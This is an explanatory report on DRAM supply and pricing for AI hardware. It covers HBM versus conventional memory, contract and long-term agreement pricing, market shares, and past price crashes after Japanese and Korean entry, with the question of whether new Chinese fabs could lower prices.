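# DRAM supply and prices in AI hardware, and whether new Chinese fabs could lower them

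## What is DRAM, and which kinds does AI hardware use?

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the fast working memory that holds the data a computer's processor is using. Phones, laptops and servers need it, as does every AI accelerator, the specialised processor (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) that trains and runs AI models. Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's supply. DRAM prices have multiplied since the middle of 2025. The industry's revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. The market researcher Counterpoint, whose figures appear in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), attributes the increase mainly to higher prices, as the amount of memory shipped rose only slightly.

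Two Chinese companies are adding capacity during this shortage. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is already the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash storage chips, is now entering DRAM. Whether their factories could lower the price of memory for AI depends on what they can make, who can buy it and how soon it arrives. It also depends on whether "lower" means below today's prices or below what prices would have been without the new supply. The second is much easier to achieve and can happen even while prices keep rising.

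### How DRAM stores a bit

A DRAM chip stores each bit, a 0 or 1, in a cell with one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor is either charged or uncharged, and the transistor is the switch that connects it to the rest of the chip. To access data, a circuit called the memory controller opens a whole row of cells, reads or writes the required columns, and closes the row. Reading disturbs the charge, so the chip has to write the values back.

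Charge also leaks out of cells that aren't being read, so the controller refreshes every row on a fixed schedule. *EasyDRAM* (2025) gives the interval as 32 milliseconds for DDR5, the current standard for servers and PCs, and 64 milliseconds for the older DDR4. To refresh all the rows of a DDR5 chip in time, the controller sends a refresh command every 3.9 microseconds. DRAM is called "dynamic" because of this constant rewriting. The data disappears soon after the power goes off.

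DRAM is useful despite its leakage because each cell is tiny. Static RAM (SRAM), the memory inside processor chips, needs six transistors per bit, which makes it fast and stable but far too bulky to hold a large AI model. DRAM makers save more space by building very tall, narrow capacitors. *Towards Memory Specialization* (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025) notes that this shape makes it impractical to put DRAM on the same chip as high-performance logic. DRAM is therefore made on separate chips in specialised factories.

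DRAM makers are also finding it harder to fit more bits on each chip. Ma and Patterson calculate in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that a fourfold increase over the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years, while earlier fourfold increases took three to six. As density growth slows, the industry must rely more on new factory capacity to increase supply.

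Flash, the memory in solid-state drives and YMTC's established product, keeps its contents without power and packs in far more data than DRAM, but it is slow to read and wears out with repeated writing. Reading from DRAM takes roughly 10 to 100 nanoseconds, while reading from a flash card takes tens of thousands of nanoseconds. Flash also delivers data in blocks of several kilobytes, even if the processor wants only a few bytes. Ma and Patterson see a role for stacks of fast flash that would hold data an AI model seldom changes, but they write that a system would still need ordinary DRAM for everything else.

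### Where memory sits in an AI server

AI hardware uses the same basic DRAM cell in several kinds of package. The fastest is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking up to 16 DRAM chips and wiring them together vertically. They mount the stack beside the accelerator's processor, on a slice of silicon that connects the two.

HBM gets its speed from the width of that connection. At 6.4 gigabits per second per data line, a DDR5 module, which has 64 data lines, delivers about 51 gigabytes per second. An HBM4 stack running at the same rate has 2,048 lines and delivers about 1,638 gigabytes per second, or 32 times as much. Wiring that dense works only over very short distances, so HBM has to sit next to the processor and a buyer cannot add more of it later. Li and colleagues point out that the difficult packaging also lowers manufacturing yield and makes HBM substantially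 more expensive than ordinary DDR memory.

In this report, "conventional DRAM" means all other DRAM. The main kind in data centres is server DRAM, which consists of DDR5 chips on plug-in modules called RDIMMs. These modules sit beside the server's central processor (CPU). A second kind, LPDDR, began as low-power memory for phones. Manufacturers normally solder it to the circuit board, but some newer AI systems use LPDDR on small modules. The rough comparison below comes from Ma and Patterson.

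| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 | 1,638 | 40 |
| One DDR5 module | 64 | 51 | 12 |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 | 51 | 3 |
| One flash card | 4,096 | 4 (reading) | 50 |

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a current rack-scale AI system, uses both HBM and LPDDR. Each of its 72 Rubin GPUs has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in eight stacks, and NVIDIA lists the total bandwidth per GPU as 19.2 terabytes per second. Each of the 36 Vera CPUs has up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, on modules that Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* identifies as SOCAMM2. By NVIDIA's figures, that makes 20.7 terabytes of HBM4 and 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X across the rack.

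Nearly three quarters of the memory in one of the most advanced AI racks on sale is conventional DRAM. A maker that cannot produce HBM might therefore still affect the cost of AI hardware, either by supplying conventional DRAM for it or by supplying other buyers who compete for the same chips.

Conventional DRAM is also becoming more important to AI as the number of CPUs grows. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, rely heavily on the CPU to schedule work and prepare data. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* describes a shift from one CPU for every eight GPUs toward one for every four or fewer. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* projects a shift from one CPU for every four GPUs toward one for each GPU. Despite their different starting points, both firms expect the change to raise demand for the memory beside the CPU.

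### What AI models keep in memory

A language model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and all of them must be kept in memory while the model runs. At two bytes per weight, a common precision, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Larger models don't fit on a single accelerator. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which takes up 746 gigabytes, while a high-end GPU has 288, so at least three GPUs are needed just to hold the weights. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design that activates only a fraction of the weights for each word. This reduces computation but saves hardly any memory capacity, because the model may need any of the experts next.

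The second large item is the key-value cache. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and to choose the next token it refers back to all the earlier ones. The cache stores the intermediate results for those earlier tokens so that the processor need not compute them again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for a single request, at two bytes per number, as:

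2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes

The first 2 is there because the model stores both a "key" and a "value" for each token. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so each token takes up about a third of a megabyte. A context of 4,000 tokens, a few pages of text, takes up 1.3 gigabytes. A context of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a book, takes up 43 gigabytes for each user.

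Engineers can reduce the memory a model needs. In GPT-3, an older model, each attention head keeps its own keys and values. Its cache for 128,000 tokens would take 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for its weights. Later designs shrink the cache by letting groups of heads share keys and values. Compression methods can also store weights in three or four bits instead of sixteen with little loss of accuracy. Demand for memory has grown anyway, as models and contexts have become larger and the number of users has increased.

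Memory capacity also limits how many people one accelerator can serve. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of HBM. The weights take 64 gigabytes, leaving 16 for the cache. Each request with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 2, so the GPU can handle eight at a time. If a ninth user arrives, the system must make someone wait, discard a cache and recompute it later, or move idle caches to the larger memory beside the CPU. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, chuanli11 (2026) expects the faster link between CPU and GPU in the new racks to help with moving caches.

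Buyers pay the high price of HBM for its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to processor. Capacity alone would not justify the price. A model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, and computing power is usually the limit. It generates an answer one token at a time, and the processor has to fetch the weights and the cache from memory again for each token. For a single user, the minimum time per token is therefore roughly the combined size of the weights and the cache divided by the bandwidth.

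Applied to the 140-gigabyte model on one Rubin GPU, this gives about 7 milliseconds per token, or at most 137 tokens per second. At the speed of a single DDR5 module, each token would take almost three seconds. Filling the context to 128,000 tokens adds 43 gigabytes to the data read at each step and cuts the Rubin GPU's maximum to about 105 tokens per second. A faster processor would not help in any of these cases, and processors have been improving faster than memory. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022 the computing speed of NVIDIA's GPUs, by one standard measure, rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

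Real systems differ from this simple model in two ways. Operators process many requests together, so each read of the weights serves all of them, although each request still needs its own cache. Small models also may not use all the available bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights answering one user at a time. An inexpensive L4 GPU reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while an H100 reached only 27%. This is a reason not to buy the fastest memory for a small robot or a personal assistant, but it is much less relevant to data centres that run large models for many users at once.

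### Wafers, chips and gigabytes

DRAM starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A factory, or fab, builds the circuits on it layer by layer over hundreds of steps and then cuts it into chips, also called dies. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month.

The amount of memory a fab produces also depends on its process node and its yield. The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology. Newer nodes make smaller cells, which fit more bits on each wafer. Yield is the share of chips that work. Two fabs that each run 100,000 wafers a month can therefore deliver very different amounts of memory, especially if one of them makes HBM, which uses more wafer area per bit. Bit supply, the total amount of memory delivered, reflects all of these factors.

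The industry measures chips in gigabits (Gb) and finished products in gigabytes (GB), and 8 gigabits make 1 gigabyte. A 16-gigabit chip holds 2 gigabytes, so a 64-gigabyte module needs 32 of them, not counting any extra chips for error correction. Prices convert the same way, so Counterpoint's average of $1.90 per gigabit for the third quarter of 2026 is about $15 per gigabyte.

### The makers and their shares

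The research firm TrendForce publishes a widely used quarterly ranking of DRAM makers. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* reproduces its last full table, which covers the second quarter of 2026. For the third quarter, Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports TrendForce's market share figures for the three large makers but not for CXMT. Counterpoint separately estimates CXMT's share for that quarter.

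| Maker | TrendForce, Q1 2026 | TrendForce, Q2 2026 | TrendForce, Q3 2026 | Counterpoint, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38.5% | 39.4% | 37.8% | 38% |
| SK hynix | 28.8% | 24.9% | 28.7% | 29% |
| Micron | 22.4% | 23.3% | 20.6% | 21% |
| CXMT | 7.6% | 9.5% | not reported | 9% |

The two firms' figures agree closely where they overlap. TrendForce's third-quarter revenue figures leave just under 10% of the market for CXMT and a few very small suppliers combined, which fits Counterpoint's 9% for CXMT. CXMT's share was 5% a year earlier, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Most of the remaining share belongs to Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond, which make older types of DRAM that the large makers are abandoning.

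These are shares of revenue, so they can change a lot even if a company makes the same amount of memory. SK hynix's share fell almost four percentage points in the second quarter and recovered in the third. TrendForce says it fell because HBM made up more of SK hynix's output than of its rivals', which held back its average price while conventional DRAM prices soared. In the third quarter, steep price rises on products for cloud companies pushed its average price up again.

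A memory maker's share of revenue can differ from its share of the bits shipped. In the third quarter, YMTC shipped 16% of the world's flash bits but earned only 13% of flash revenue, according to Counterpoint figures reported by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *第三季全球NAND營收季增23%創新高 Samsung居首* (2026). Its revenue share was lower because it sells mostly outside the server market, at lower prices. It ranked third in the world by bits and fifth by revenue. CXMT earns 9% of DRAM revenue, but its share of the bits, which are what relieve a shortage, could likewise be larger or smaller.

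## How are DRAM prices set?

DRAM prices depend on how the buyer purchases it. Large buyers negotiate contracts with the makers every quarter, smaller ones buy on a spot market, and the few companies that need HBM negotiate its price once a year. In 2026 many of the largest buyers also signed agreements that run for three to five years. A change in supply therefore affects what some buyers pay within days and what others pay much later, if at all.

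### Quarterly contracts and the spot market

Cloud companies, server manufacturers and makers of PCs and phones buy most of their conventional DRAM directly from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The two sides usually agree on volumes and prices one quarter at a time, and the agreed price is known as the contract price. These deals are private, so the contract prices quoted in the news are averages that research firms compile from surveys, and a given company may pay more or less. In July 2026, for example, TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecast that server DRAM contract prices would rise by 13–18% in the third quarter. It added that makers might keep raising their quotations before the quarter ended.

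The spot market handles memory for immediate delivery and accounts for a small part of sales. Traders sell surplus chips to module assemblers and to electronics firms too small to negotiate with a memory maker. Spot prices change daily, so they often change direction before contract prices do, and both buyers and makers watch them when negotiating contracts. If chips cost much more on the spot market than under contract, makers can justify asking for a higher contract price next quarter. But because so little memory trades on the spot market, a few traders selling off stock can push the spot price down without lowering what data centres pay.

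### Yearly negotiations for HBM

HBM has few buyers, chiefly NVIDIA and other companies that design AI accelerators, such as AMD and Broadcom. They negotiate prices with the three large makers once a year, for delivery the following year. Both sides need the notice because the maker has to reserve wafers and stacking equipment, and the buyer has to test each maker's stacks with its own processor. But a price fixed for a year can quickly become outdated.

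NVIDIA opened talks for its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Initial 2026 prices for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, were well below those of 2025. Within months, cloud companies were stocking up on server DRAM and a shortage had spread through the market. Conventional DRAM prices rose at each quarterly negotiation, while HBM buyers held contracts signed before the shortage. DRAM makers reopened some of those contracts, but TrendForce still expected the average HBM3E price to increase only slightly in 2026.

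The next full round of HBM price negotiations, for 2027 supply, ran from the spring of 2026 into October. TrendForce forecasts an average HBM price of $3.84 per gigabit in 2027, up 121% from $1.74 in 2026 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). Samsung told investors in late October that it had sold its entire 2027 supply at its target prices (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Micron had contracted most of its 2027 supply by the end of September, at sharply higher prices (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*).

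What each customer pays is secret, and two second-hand estimates conflict. The investment bank Cantor heard at a trade show in August that SK hynix had set its HBM4 price at $4 per gigabit for NVIDIA, $4.50 for Broadcom and $5 for AMD (박, 2026, *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). In October an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities said some of SK hynix's HBM4 was selling for only a little over $3, even after renegotiation.

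### How makers divide wafers between HBM and conventional DRAM

HBM and conventional DRAM start on the same kind of wafer in the same fabs, so every wafer used for one is unavailable for the other. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates how the three large makers divide their production:

| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits |
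|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% |

By the 2026 figures, HBM takes up 22% of DRAM wafers but provides only 9% of the bits, so a wafer of conventional DRAM yields almost three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. HBM therefore has to sell for almost three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for more than that to bring in the same profit, because stacking and packaging add costs.

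This threshold explains why some makers had begun to move capacity from HBM back to DDR5 by the first quarter of 2026. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much per bit as server DDR5, so makers had good reason to move wafers into it. This gap shrank as conventional DRAM prices rose. TrendForce calculates that by that quarter, a wafer used for 64-gigabyte DDR5 modules brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM.

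The prices of HBM and conventional DRAM are linked because makers can move wafers between the two. When conventional DRAM is more profitable, makers can charge more for HBM, because buyers who refuse to pay risk losing the wafers. When conventional prices fall, makers produce more HBM, which puts downward pressure on its price too. In principle, a company that makes no HBM can therefore influence its price. The adjustment is slow because makers have already promised much of their HBM, and stacking lines and customers' tests limit how quickly they can increase output.

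Even the 2027 increase may not restore HBM's old advantage. TrendForce's HBM figure of $3.84 per gigabit is about twice Counterpoint's $1.90 average for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, and the threshold is closer to three times. This comparison mixes two firms' figures and two periods, but it fits what SK hynix told investors. *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026) reports that the company expects the profit gap between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow meaningfully, which does not mean the gap will close. Makers still have a reason to keep supplying HBM at a lower profit, because without it there would be fewer AI servers, and those servers also need large amounts of conventional DRAM.

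### Long-term agreements

Memory makers have signed "long-term agreements" for years, but the older ones were short and non-binding. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called the name a misnomer at a conference in August 2026. *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026) reports that Mehrotra said the old agreements lasted 12 months and amounted to a handshake. Customers could cut their orders when prices fell.

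The new agreements usually last five years, and Micron has disclosed the most about their terms. Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), a transcript of its June call with investors, describes 16 agreements, most of which run to the end of 2030. They are "take-or-pay" contracts, so a customer has to pay for the agreed volume whether or not it wants the memory. Customers also put up $22 billion as security, including $18 billion in cash. The other $4 billion is in letters of credit (Fortune, 2026). By the end of September, Micron had 26 agreements with a combined minimum value of about $150 billion, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026).

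Prices under these contracts can still change. Micron's largest agreements set a ceiling at the market price of the second quarter of 2026 and a floor below it. The price resets to the market each quarter but stays between those limits (Futurum Group, *Micron Q3 FY 2026*, 2026). Other makers' contracts differ. Prices are generally renegotiated once or twice a year (박, *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, 2026), and Samsung extends its five-year agreements by a year every year to keep them about five years long. *详解存储长协* (研外之意, 2026), which draws on a Goldman Sachs comparison of the makers' terms, notes that some new contracts have a floor but no ceiling.

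If the market price of memory collapsed in 2029, customers with these contracts would still have to buy their agreed volumes at the floor price. Micron expects even its floor prices to earn a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) well above that of the best quarter in any earlier cycle.

### Why small gaps move prices so much

DRAM prices can move sharply because neither buyers nor makers can adjust quantities much in the short run. In the quarter that ended in May 2026, Micron's average DRAM price rose by more than 60%, while its DRAM shipments grew by a low single-digit percentage. Higher production costs account for little of that increase. Micron (2026) reported company revenue of $41.5 billion for that quarter, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier, while its cost of goods sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion.

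A DRAM fab costs so much to build that its owner normally runs it close to full capacity, even when demand is weak. Producers therefore have little spare capacity to use when prices rise, and a new fab takes years to build. Nothing can replace DRAM in a server or an accelerator, so buyers can only use less of it. TrendForce has found cloud companies and server makers switching some systems from 96- and 128-gigabyte modules to 32- and 64-gigabyte ones. But a company that has already paid for processors, buildings and power is unlikely to leave them idle because memory is expensive. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The increase came partly from multi-year memory deals, even as higher component costs cut into NVIDIA's expected margin.

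Economists measure this kind of responsiveness as price elasticity. A demand elasticity of 0.3 means that buyers purchase 0.3% less when the price rises by 1%. A supply elasticity of 0.1 means that makers deliver 0.1% more. If something else changes supply, such as a new fab, the price has to move until buyers want exactly what makers deliver. For small changes this gives:

percentage price change ≈ −(percentage supply change) ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

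The supply change here is the extra amount that makers would offer at the old price. Suppose that a new fab adds 4% to the world's supply, and that the elasticity is 0.3 for demand and 0.1 for supply. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for DRAM. The price falls by about 4 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 10%. At that lower price, buyers take 3% more memory and makers cut output by 1%, which together account for the 4%.

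Over several years, buyers can redesign their products and makers can build or cancel fabs, so both elasticities are larger. If they add up to 1.6 instead of 0.4, the same 4% of extra supply lowers the price by only 2.5%. An early price drop can therefore fade as other makers scale back their plans.

Extra demand raises prices in the same way that extra supply lowers them. People Cantor met at the August trade show thought demand was growing 5 to 10 percentage points faster than supply. With the elasticities above, that gap would raise prices by roughly 12 to 25%. Micron's increase was several times larger and took only three months, so either the true elasticities are much lower, the gap was much wider, or buyers were ordering more than they needed.

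### Where the approximation fails

The formula works poorly for large changes, because it draws a straight line where the real relationship curves. If the elasticities stay constant, the exact result is:

new price ÷ old price = (1 + supply change) raised to the power of −1 ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With the same elasticities of 0.3 and 0.1, the two methods compare as follows.

| Change in supply | Approximate price change | Exact price change |
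|---|---|---|
| +4% | −10% | −9% |
| +20% | −50% | −37% |
| +50% | −125% (impossible) | −64% |
| −20% | +50% | +75% |

Losing a fifth of supply raises the price by far more than gaining a fifth lowers it. Even the exact version assumes that elasticities are the same at every price, which is unlikely over such a range. A maker with full fabs can cut output when prices fall but can hardly increase it when prices rise.

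The formula also assumes that buyers purchase less when prices rise, but buyers who expect further increases may purchase more. In July 2026 TrendForce observed that even companies with enough DRAM for the rest of the year had a strong incentive to build up stocks for 2027. Some were already accumulating memory because they lacked the CPUs to use it. Stockpiling raises prices beyond what actual use would justify. When expectations change, these companies can stop buying and use up their stocks, and prices can then fall much faster than the growth in supply would suggest.

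The formula also assumes that anyone willing to pay the going price can buy. In a severe shortage, makers may charge less than the market would bear and turn some customers away. Phone and PC makers have been putting less memory in their products, and people at the August trade show told Cantor this was because of a lack of supply, not high prices. When customers are waiting, the first extra chips go to unmet orders, and prices may not fall until those orders are filled.

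### How much of 2027 is already committed

From 2023 to 2025, long-term agreements covered 20–30% of the industry's supply. By October 2026, they covered up to 70% of the large makers' capacity, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). Estimates for individual makers vary. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) gave a breakdown in September, and *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT* (Li, 2026) gives the highest figure. *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"* (권, 2026) gives Samsung's own target.

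| Maker | Share committed | What the share refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | about 80% | planned memory output in 2027 | Li |
| Samsung | 60–70% | target for capacity in 2030 | 권 |
| Samsung and SK hynix | about 70% | capacity reserved for long-term agreements | Han |
| SK hynix | 50–60% | long-term agreements as of August | 研外之意 |
| Micron | about 60% | capacity under long-term agreements | Han |
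| Micron | over 75% | output in 2027 | 鲍 |

Some of the differences come from what each figure counts. HBM is the most heavily committed type of DRAM. *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Samsung's five-year contracts cover 70% of its conventional DRAM and all of its HBM. A figure for 2027 can also include shorter commitments that will have expired by 2030. Together, the figures suggest that between a fifth and two fifths of the three makers' 2027 output was still uncommitted this autumn. A commitment to buy doesn't necessarily fix the price, since prices in many of the contracts follow the market within limits.

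When DRAM prices rise, a price ceiling in a contract mainly shifts the increase onto other buyers. TrendForce expected this from the third quarter of 2026, with price rises falling mainly on customers without long-term agreements and on extra memory sold outside those agreements. If half of all sales are at their ceilings and the average price rises by 15%, the price of the other half must rise by 30%. A buyer with a ceiling also pays the open-market price for anything beyond its agreed volume, so the ceiling may not reduce the memory cost of adding one more server.

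The ceilings are also limited in what they cover. Micron expects only about 40% of its revenue to come from agreements with fixed prices or with ceilings near the second-quarter level, even after it has signed all the agreements it plans. The ceilings apply to existing products, and Micron can negotiate a premium for new ones, such as later generations of HBM. AI companies adopt new memory quickly, so they will lose part of their protection well before 2030.

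These contracts also change who benefits from new supply. If three quarters of the market has fixed volumes, an extra 1% of world supply equals 4% of the remaining quarter. With the illustrative elasticities used earlier, the open-market price would fall by about 10%, compared with 2.5% if the whole market could respond. The actual effect would be smaller, because companies with contracts also buy on the open market. A company paying a ceiling price would save nothing on its contracted memory until the market price fell below the ceiling, and a company already paying its floor price would save nothing more. New supply could therefore help smaller buyers and PC makers considerably while barely changing what the largest AI companies pay under their existing contracts.

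### What three dominant sellers can do

A seller with a large market share has less to gain from expanding, because extra output lowers the price of everything else it sells. With the elasticities used above, adding 1% to the world's DRAM supply lowers the price by about 2.5%. If Samsung, with 38% of the market, added that much, it would sell 2.6% more memory at a price 2.5% lower, so its revenue would hardly change and it would have paid for the extra capacity. If CXMT, with 9%, added the same amount, it would sell 11% more and its revenue would rise by about 8%. This calculation treats revenue shares as shares of output. It also overstates how much a new fab would lower the price, because elasticities are larger over the years a fab takes to build.

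The three large makers can therefore profit from investing cautiously. Micron told investors in June that it would "remain disciplined" and align its supply plans with the market. But it doesn't seem to be trying to prolong the shortage, since it planned capital expenditure of about $27 billion for its 2026 financial year and about $25 billion for just the first half of the next. *三星电话会* (董) reports that Samsung attributes the lack of supply to the time a new fab needs to begin production, which is more than three years. Underinvestment before the boom may have contributed to the shortage, but the makers could not end it quickly now even if they wanted to.

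DRAM makers can also decide who gets the memory they make. Samsung has said that nearly every customer wants a long-term agreement and that it cannot meet all the requests. Module makers are in a weak position because they buy whatever the DRAM makers have not promised to larger customers. In September 2026, Han reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that DRAM makers were restricting supply further. This rationing gives buyers another reason to sign five-year agreements, even at prices they would once have refused.

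Take-or-pay contracts make it harder for a new maker to win customers. A buyer gains little from a cheaper offer because it has to pay for its original order anyway, so a new maker can compete only for demand the contracts don't cover. The contracts protect established makers' prices, but they may also lead those makers to invest more by reducing the risk that new fabs will be underused in the next downturn.

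None of this is illegal in itself. A company may decide on its own to build fewer fabs, charge as much as customers will pay or favour its largest customers, even if it correctly expects its rivals to do the same. Competition law in the United States, the European Union and South Korea forbids companies from agreeing to fix prices or limit output. Samsung and Hynix, as SK hynix was then called, were among several DRAM makers that pleaded guilty to such an agreement in the United States in the 2000s. Similar behaviour is not enough to prove collusion, because three independent companies with full fabs and the same desperate customers would probably all raise prices. Investigators would need evidence of an agreement, such as messages in which rivals exchanged pricing or production plans. Long contracts can also be illegal if a dominant seller uses them to shut out competitors, depending on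 how much of the market they close off and for how long.

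## What happened to prices when new makers entered before?

Newcomers have won a large share of the DRAM market twice. Japanese companies did so in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and South Korean companies followed from the mid-1980s. A third expansion, by Taiwanese makers and Germany's Qimonda, ended in the glut of 2007–2009. Prices collapsed during all three episodes, but weak demand contributed each time, and the market has since had similar busts without a large entrant.

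DRAM also used to get cheaper almost every year, whoever was making it, because each generation of chips stored more bits at little extra cost. A price fall after a new maker arrives therefore proves little unless it is faster than usual. The economist Kenneth Flamm gives these average rates of decline:

| Period | Average price fall per year | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | 45.5% | Japanese makers' first large gains |
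| 1980–1985 | 43.5% | Japanese makers overtake US ones |
| 1985–1990 | 24.7% | US firms leave; US–Japan agreement |
| 1990–1995 | 17.4% | Korean makers gain share; PC boom |
| 1995–1999 | 46.4% | Worldwide glut |

DRAM prices fell most slowly in the early 1990s, when Korean makers were expanding quickly. Demand was growing so fast that it absorbed most of the added supply.

### Japan's rise and the crash of 1985

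In 1978 US firms had 70% of the world DRAM market and Japanese firms had less than 30%. By 1986 the US share had fallen to 20% and the Japanese share had peaked at 75%. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) traces the start of this shift to a shortage. US makers had invested cautiously after the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese companies supplied the missing chips, and by 1979 they had 40% of the market for 16-kilobit (16K) chips. In the next recession US firms cut back again while Japanese firms kept investing, and by the end of 1981 they had 70% of the market for 64K chips.

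Between 1978 and 1985 Japanese chipmakers spent about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16% for US firms. Most of them belonged to large electronics companies with close ties to banks, so they could keep building through years of losses. Their US rivals were mainly mid-sized firms that sold little except chips.

The worst price collapse came in 1984–85. A 64K chip fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by the middle of 1985, and the newer 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. At the usual pace of the 1970s, prices would have fallen by about half in that time, so the 64K chip ended up at roughly half the price that trend would have given.

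Irwin considers a slump in computer sales the root cause of the price collapse. US microcomputer shipments grew fivefold in three years, then fell 8% in 1985. Japanese capacity made the collapse worse because the owners kept their fabs running. A US government working group calculated that falling demand caused three quarters of the drop in US chip companies' revenue that year, and lost market share caused the rest. This split probably understates the effect of Japanese expansion, because extra chips that push down the price shrink every maker's revenue, even if nobody loses market share.

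The crash drove most US firms out of DRAM. Mostek went bankrupt, and Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor switched to other chips. Only Texas Instruments and Micron still made DRAM in the United States for sale to other companies. Japanese makers lost money and laid off workers too, but they stayed in the market.

### The 1986 US–Japan agreement

In September 1986 the US and Japanese governments signed an agreement to stop Japanese companies from dumping chips, or selling them abroad below fair value. The US Commerce Department set a minimum US price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, also pressed its companies to produce and export less. By late September the US price of a 256K chip had almost doubled, but it came down when the department revised the minimum prices. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs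 on $300 million of Japanese goods because his administration believed Japan was not keeping to the agreement.

Computer sales then recovered while Japanese output was still restricted. The price of a 256K chip, which normally fell over time, rose 59%, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimates that the agreement had about the same effect on the market for 64K and 256K chips as a 25% increase in Japanese makers' costs. Most of the profit went to Japan. Japanese firms made about 90% of the memory output that benefited from the price floor, according to *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994).

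The agreement also covered EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, but their price did not jump. US companies had never left that market, and Japanese makers had a much smaller share of it. This suggests that US companies' earlier exit from DRAM helped make the jump in DRAM prices possible. Japanese expansion had lowered DRAM prices at first, but it left buyers with few alternatives when the Japanese makers later cut output.

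Higher prices did not bring the US firms back, and the new competition came from South Korea instead. In 1989 several chip and computer companies planned a joint DRAM maker called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few buyers would invest or commit to purchases.

### Korean entry and the crash of 1996

Korean companies began their main push into memory chips in 1983 (Mushkudiani, 2000, *The Korean Semiconductor Industry*). The 1986 US-Japan chip agreement helped them by raising prices while leaving them free to expand. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* reports that Korea's share of DRAM sales rose from 3% in 1987 to nearly 19% in 1991, while Japan's fell from nearly 80% to 57%. By 1996 Korea had about 40%, roughly the same as Japan.

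The newspaper credited Korean exports with helping to lower chip costs for PC makers. That is plausible, even though prices were falling more slowly than before. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* says that the world chip market grew by 30% a year from 1993 to 1996 as people bought PCs to run Windows. Without the Korean fabs, DRAM prices would probably have fallen even more slowly, or risen.

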